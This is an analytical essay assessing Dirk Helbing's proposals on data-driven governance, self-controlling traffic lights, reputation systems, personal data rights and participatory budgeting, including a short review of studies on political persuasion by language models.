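The evidence on how easily companies can manipulate people is also weaker than he suggested. In the 2014 draft, Helbing wrote that a Facebook experiment with 600 million users had shown it was possible to manipulate people's moods. The experiment changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, so his figure was almost 900 times too high. As Esther Dyson explains, Facebook showed some users slightly more positive posts and others slightly gloomier ones, and their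 own posts shifted in the same direction. But what people write is only a rough guide to how they feel.

AI is a more powerful tool for persuasion than a news feed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Models that were simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up on one model a month later, at least a third of the effect remained.

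According to the manifesto, manipulation had to fit each individual closely to go unnoticed. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.43 points to persuasion on average, and never more than 1 point with any method. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, and training models specifically for persuasion also helped. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

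Other researchers have found larger effects of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of 900 participants by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But the two persuaders differed in more than their access to data, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as mixed.

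It is also unsettled whether AI is generally more persuasive than people. In an August 2025 trial reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing for immigration had an average effect about 50% larger than the human comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, though many of the studies available at the time used older models.

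These experiments tested open argument, but nudging often works through defaults and the order of options, so the experiments don't settle how well big nudging would work. They do suggest that Helbing worried too much about profiles and not enough about ordinary persuasion. A company could influence millions of people without knowing anything about them if they all asked its chatbot for advice and it gave them the same slanted facts.

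### One goal for everyone

Even if a ruler could predict society's behavior well and control it, he would still have to decide what to aim for. The Scientific American article asks whether he should maximize income or sustainability, power or peace, happiness or life expectancy. More data can show what he would give up with each choice, but not which to prefer. Helbing adds that people may not notice a bad goal for many years, and that disaster could follow if everyone had been pursuing it. He recommends that different people and places try different things, much as an investor diversifies a portfolio.

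This is probably his best argument, since it would hold even with unlimited computing power and no false alarms. It is weaker where everyone needs a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, or where one region's bad choice may harm its neighbours, as with pollution or infectious disease. A king could also let regions experiment, but he would still decide which results counted as success, and his subjects could not replace him if he chose badly.

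Helbing's recent work puts more weight on such questions of value and power. In the abstract of *Revisiting big data optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) criticize bias, measurement error and too much reliance on prediction, especially where automated decisions replace human judgement. They say that data-driven methods also affect who holds power and whether people trust institutions. In a July 2025 version of the abstract, they called for "a more balanced approach to big data", but in the 2026 version they call for a "fundamental reorientation", away from short-term optimization and towards resilience and public participation in oversight. This critique is easier to defend than the argument that processors can't keep up with data, because it doesn't depend on computers staying too slow.

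### The forecast about China

In April 2015, Helbing wrote that it was probably possible to run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but not well "and not for long". In a footnote, he expected China to undergo a major transformation towards democracy "in the coming years". He based this partly on a statistical analysis by Jürgen Mimkes, who concluded that countries tend to become democratic once income per person passes a certain level. He also took China's growing efforts to control information as a first sign of instability.

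China grew richer, but the transformation did not come. In 2018 its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. In hindsight, the controls on information that Helbing read as weakness look more like evidence that the government could keep its power. Even in 2015, he should have been more cautious about the income rule, because Singapore was already among the richest countries in the world and the same party had governed it since 1959.

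China's response to Covid-19 supports Helbing better. For almost three years the government pursued one goal, stopping infections, with mass testing, lockdowns and phone codes that determined where people could go. At first this kept deaths very low. But officials kept the policy after more contagious variants had made it far more costly. They then abandoned it abruptly in December 2022, after street protests, when many old people had not had a booster. This is much like the failure Helbing feared from applying a single goal to everyone, except that the government survived.

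## What did Helbing want instead, and has it worked?

Helbing's alternative to the wise king is assisted self-organization. He would slightly change how the parts of a system interact and let a better order emerge, rather than direct each part. In *Digitally Assisted Self-Organization*, a chapter of the printed book that he posted online in 2018, Helbing describes this as intervening at the right moment "in a minimally invasive way". The parts need real-time measurements to react to present conditions, and good rules for reacting to one another. Helbing (2015) admits in the draft chapter *The Self-Organizing Society* that finding such rules "is not trivial at all".

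### Traffic lights that control themselves

His best example is a method for traffic lights. Engineers usually plan a cycle for a typical rush hour, but traffic varies so much from minute to minute that no real rush hour quite matches the plan. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, let each junction set its own green times. They took the idea from crowds at a bottleneck, where people from one side push through until the pressure on the other side is greater and the direction flips.

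For each road, the junction estimates the number of cars, n, that it could clear if it started serving that road now. This includes cars in the queue, cars that will join before it clears, and any group that will arrive just as it disappears. The junction also estimates the green time, g, that these cars need. Switching to another road costs a setup time, s, of about 5 seconds while the junction empties, and a penalty, p, for the time lost in switching back later. The road's priority is

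n / (p + s + g)

or roughly the number of cars cleared per second. The road with the highest priority gets the green light. Because n includes cars that are still on their way, a road's priority jumps when a group of cars comes within range, and the light can turn green before they have to stop. Several junctions doing this in a row can produce a green wave that nobody planned.

But this rule neglects small roads. Suppose a one-lane side street has a green light and clears a car every two seconds, so its priority is 0.5. Twenty cars are waiting on a two-lane main street, which clears a car every second. The main street's priority is 20 / (5 + 5 + 20), or 0.67, so the light switches before the side street's queue clears. If the main street stays busy, the side street's queue may grow until it blocks the junction behind it. In simulations of a single junction, the priority rule beat a fixed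 cycle in light traffic but became unstable once demand passed about 60% of capacity.

Linked junctions can fail even if each would work well alone. Lämmer and Helbing simulated two junctions with a simpler rule, which kept the light green for each queue until it was empty. Each junction held up traffic bound for the other, which wasted green time, and the queues kept growing.

They therefore added a stabilizing rule that overrides the priorities. A road joins a waiting list when the number of cars expected on it reaches a threshold, and the junction serves the listed roads in order. The threshold falls as the interval between green lights grows. If the target interval is 120 seconds and the maximum is 180 seconds, a side street with 180 cars an hour needs 6 expected cars to join the list at 120 seconds, 3 at 150 seconds, and none at 180 seconds. A limit on green time also stops one long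 queue from holding up everyone else.

At every level of traffic, the stabilizing rule alone did worse than a fixed cycle, but the two rules together did better.

The fixed cycle was a weak baseline, though. In a test on a network of 81 junctions, its cycles started at random times relative to one another, so it had no planned green waves. Helbing and Lämmer later compared their method with an adaptive controller that did have green waves, in a simulation of 13 junctions in the centre of Dresden. According to Our World's *Green Idea*, waits fell by 56% for buses and trams and 36% for pedestrians, but only 9% for cars and trucks.

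### Two junctions in Lucerne

The 2008 method wasn't ready for real streets. For example, it gave only one road a green light at a time. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel had to extend it to handle separate lanes and traffic flows that can safely have a green light at the same time.

In January 2020, the Swiss city of Lucerne tested a system developed from the method at two junctions on a street that carries 18,000 vehicles and about 700 buses a day. The new system ran for one week and the old one for the next, and Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas (2020) of ETH Zurich evaluated the results in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung*. The average wait fell from 35 to 27 seconds for cars, from 35 to 30 for pedestrians and from 6 to 4 for buses, as Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021) report in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt*. Waits of more than a minute became 75% less frequent for pedestrians. This was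 a fairly hard test because the old system already responded to traffic. The city kept the new system.

The trial provides limited evidence because it covered only two junctions for two weeks. The new system also had nine extra sensors. Lämmer, who co-wrote the 2021 article, co-founded the company behind the system. At one junction, the average wait for pedestrians fell only from 35 to 34 seconds, according to Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (2020).

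How much self-organization was involved is also debatable. The Lucerne system generates about 10,000 possible plans a second and follows the one that looks best for the next two minutes. This amounts to central planning at each junction, although the two junctions exchange forecasts and coordinate without a plan for the whole street.

Other researchers independently developed similar methods. *Self-organizing traffic lights* (2006) reports that, in a simulation of a Brussels avenue, waiting times were 50% lower than with the existing green wave. In Pittsburgh, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University installed a decentralized system called Surtrac at nine junctions in 2012 and reported that travel times fell by about a quarter. Helbing was right that local control can beat good conventional control, at least on the scale of a neighbourhood.

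### Do people behave like traffic lights?

In *Economics 2.0*, Helbing (2013) uses the traffic lights as a model of the economy. Junctions that minimize only their own waiting times resemble "homo economicus", the selfish person of economics textbooks. Junctions that also clear long queues before these block neighbouring junctions resemble "homo socialis", who takes other people's interests into account. Since the second kind of junction performs better than the first kind and better than a traffic control centre, Helbing concludes that economies could also regulate themselves from the bottom up.

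But the traffic lights take neighboring junctions into account only because engineers programmed every junction with the stabilizing rule. People, unlike junctions, can ignore rules or lobby to change them. The junctions also share a goal that was chosen for them. In Lucerne, the city decided how to weigh a pedestrian's wait against a bus passenger's. If traffic is a guide to society, it mainly supports local decisions under strict common rules. That is close to an ordinary regulated market, but Helbing wanted the regulation to come from below as well.

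Helbing knew that self-organization can produce financial crashes and "tragedies of the commons", in which people ruin something they share because each gains by taking more. His answer relied partly on simulations in which agents that cared about others could evolve from selfish ones. Once they cared enough, cooperation spread and they earned more than selfish agents did. But selfish people can exploit considerate ones, so he also proposed reputation systems and prices for side effects.

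Under his pricing scheme, sensors would measure harms such as noise and emissions, and whoever caused them would pay. People would also receive rewards for beneficial side effects. Such prices can work: when Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre in a 2006 trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. But politicians set that charge, and the state enforced it. In 2013 Helbing himself had cited the failure of an international carbon tax as a reason to doubt this kind of solution. Better sensors would not solve the problem of governments being unwilling to sign a treaty.

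He also wanted to measure and charge for damage to "social capital", such as trust. A sensor can record how loud a factory is, but people still have to agree on what an hour of quiet is worth, and agreeing on the value of trust is even harder. Helbing had argued against the wise king because society's goals are hard to choose, and the same difficulty applies to setting his prices.

### Can ratings replace rules?

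Helbing hoped that reputation systems would make people responsible enough for governments to drop many laws. He argued that ratings help sellers of good products charge more, and there is evidence for this. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an experienced seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards under an established identity and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under the established identity.

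Ratings are also easy to distort. Some eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly, which discouraged complaints, until eBay barred sellers in 2008 from giving buyers negative ratings. Even honest raters are influenced by earlier ratings. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake positive vote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. This is awkward for Helbing because he had warned that social influence damages the wisdom of crowds, and a rating system shows everyone what other people think.

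He anticipated some of these problems. He wanted reputation systems to punish manipulation, separate facts from opinions and advertisements, and give different weights to anonymous, pseudonymous and named ratings. Each community would judge people by several criteria of its own, so nobody would have a single score. This is the main difference from China's plan to rate its citizens, which he criticized because loans and jobs would depend on people's scores.

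The difference between separate ratings and a single score might not last, because an employer or insurer could collect someone's ratings and combine them. Pseudonyms would make this harder, but they could also let fraudsters escape bad ratings by starting again under new names, so the ratings would no longer protect people. Preventing that would require someone to keep a lasting record of who each person is.

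### An economy of projects

In Helbing's participatory market society, people would increasingly work on temporary projects that they found and organized through online platforms. He also expected co-creation, in which users and citizens help design and produce goods, services and rules. Open data would give small groups the information they needed, and personal digital assistants would help them coordinate. His examples of this economy included Wikipedia, Linux and OpenStreetMap, which by his count had 1.5 million volunteers.

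Helbing thought ordinary money was too crude a reward because it has only one dimension. People would instead have something like several bank accounts for different uses, and could earn reputation as well as money. A "data cord" would connect each digital work to its maker, who would receive a tiny payment whenever someone copied or used it.

Wikipedia and Linux show that co-creation can produce excellent things on a huge scale. But anyone can copy software for almost nothing and undo a bad edit in seconds, which isn't true of a bridge or a surgical operation. In the "sharing economy", another of Helbing's early signs, companies such as Uber instead set prices and assign work centrally. He also cited Instagram, built by 13 people, and WhatsApp, built by around 50, to show how much a few people could achieve, but Facebook had already bought both. Each new user makes such a platform more useful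 to the others, so a system that grows from the bottom up can end up under one company's control.

Helbing took Switzerland as the closest existing model for politics. He wanted laws to expire after a fixed term and, where possible, to offer two or three approved options instead of a single standard. He also suggested a formula for committees, in which a community gets a × ln W seats, rounded down, where W is its contribution (for example, the taxes it pays) and a sets the committee's size. If a is 1, a community that pays 1,000 francs gets 6 seats and one that pays 1 million gets 13. The formula limits the power of rich communities, but its results depend on the unit used for W. If the same taxes are counted in thousands of francs, the two communities get 0 and 6 seats.

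### A nervous system run by citizens

The "Planetary Nervous System" that Helbing had planned for FuturICT returned on a small scale as Nervousnet, a project at ETH Zurich. In *Smart Data*, Helbing (2015) describes it as an open platform like Wikipedia, but for real-time data from phones and other devices. Users could switch each sensor on or off, set how often it recorded, and decide which data to share. Nervousnet would anonymize the shared data and delete them after a short time. Developers could build games, scientific tools or businesses on the platform.

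By August 2015, people could download the Nervousnet app from Apple's and Google's stores, but the team was still working on end-to-end encryption and had yet to add reputation and payment systems or a store for personal data. In the abstract of *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens*, Helbing (2017) called Nervousnet "a feasible specimen of a Citizen Web", which suggests a demonstration more than a working public service. Nervousnet never gained a following anything like Wikipedia's.

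Sensor.Community, a narrower project with no connection to Helbing's group, did better than Nervousnet. Volunteers in Stuttgart started it in 2015 to measure air pollution, and it grew to more than 10,000 home-built sensors in dozens of countries. It shows that citizens will run a sensor network if they know what it is for, whereas Helbing's group asked Nervousnet users to share data for purposes that others had mostly not yet invented.

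Its privacy promises were also harder to keep than they sounded. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Removing names therefore doesn't make detailed location data anonymous. Deleting the data quickly helps more, if nobody has already copied it.

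### Data rights and filters

Helbing wanted everyone to have a personal data store, a kind of mailbox that would collect the data about them and let them decide who could use which data for what purpose. They couldn't delete accurate facts at will, but they could hide whole categories of data, such as health data, and nobody would be allowed to infer the hidden facts from other data. Public authorities might have additional access, but only under transparent laws. He also wanted organizations to label attempts at manipulation and let people opt out for free.

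European law has moved some way in this direction, though not because of the book. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people obtain their data and move it to another service. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements, and the largest must offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling. These rights strengthen individuals, but a large central authority had to impose them on companies.

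Helbing's most practical proposal may be that users should create, choose and share their own information filters. Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has let anyone publish a feed for others to use. Researchers have also tested filters that work without a platform's help. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Showing people fewer hostile political posts made their feelings toward the opposing party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. So a filter can reduce hostility a little, but people who enjoy hostile posts might choose one that adds them.

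### Voting in Aarau

The closest thing to a real test of Helbing's political ideas is a 2023 vote in Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people. The city let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects. Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three of 33 proposals.

Cities usually fund the most popular projects until the money runs out, so a large group of voters with similar tastes can take the whole budget. Aarau used the "method of equal shares", which in effect gives each voter an equal part of the budget, about 29 francs. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together from what they have left. Paying leaves them less for other projects, so voters whose favourites haven't yet won gain influence.

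Seventeen projects won, compared with seven under the usual method. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, including Helbing, 2025) reports that the winners represented more parts of the city and more kinds of voter, and that citizens preferred proportional methods like this one. But equal shares tends to favour cheap projects, so having more winners doesn't in itself show that the money did more good. Only about 8% of residents voted. The budget was also little more than 2 francs per person, and it is much easier to be generous to other groups when so little is at stake.

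Bowling Green, Kentucky, held a larger consultation in early 2025, independently of Helbing's group. Nearly 8,000 residents, around a tenth of the city, proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them through an online tool called Polis. More than 80% of voters agreed on over 2,000 of the ideas. This suggests that a divided population can find common ground online, but the residents had no budget to divide and officials didn't have to follow the results. In Aarau, people had to make trade-offs because the projects competed for the same money.
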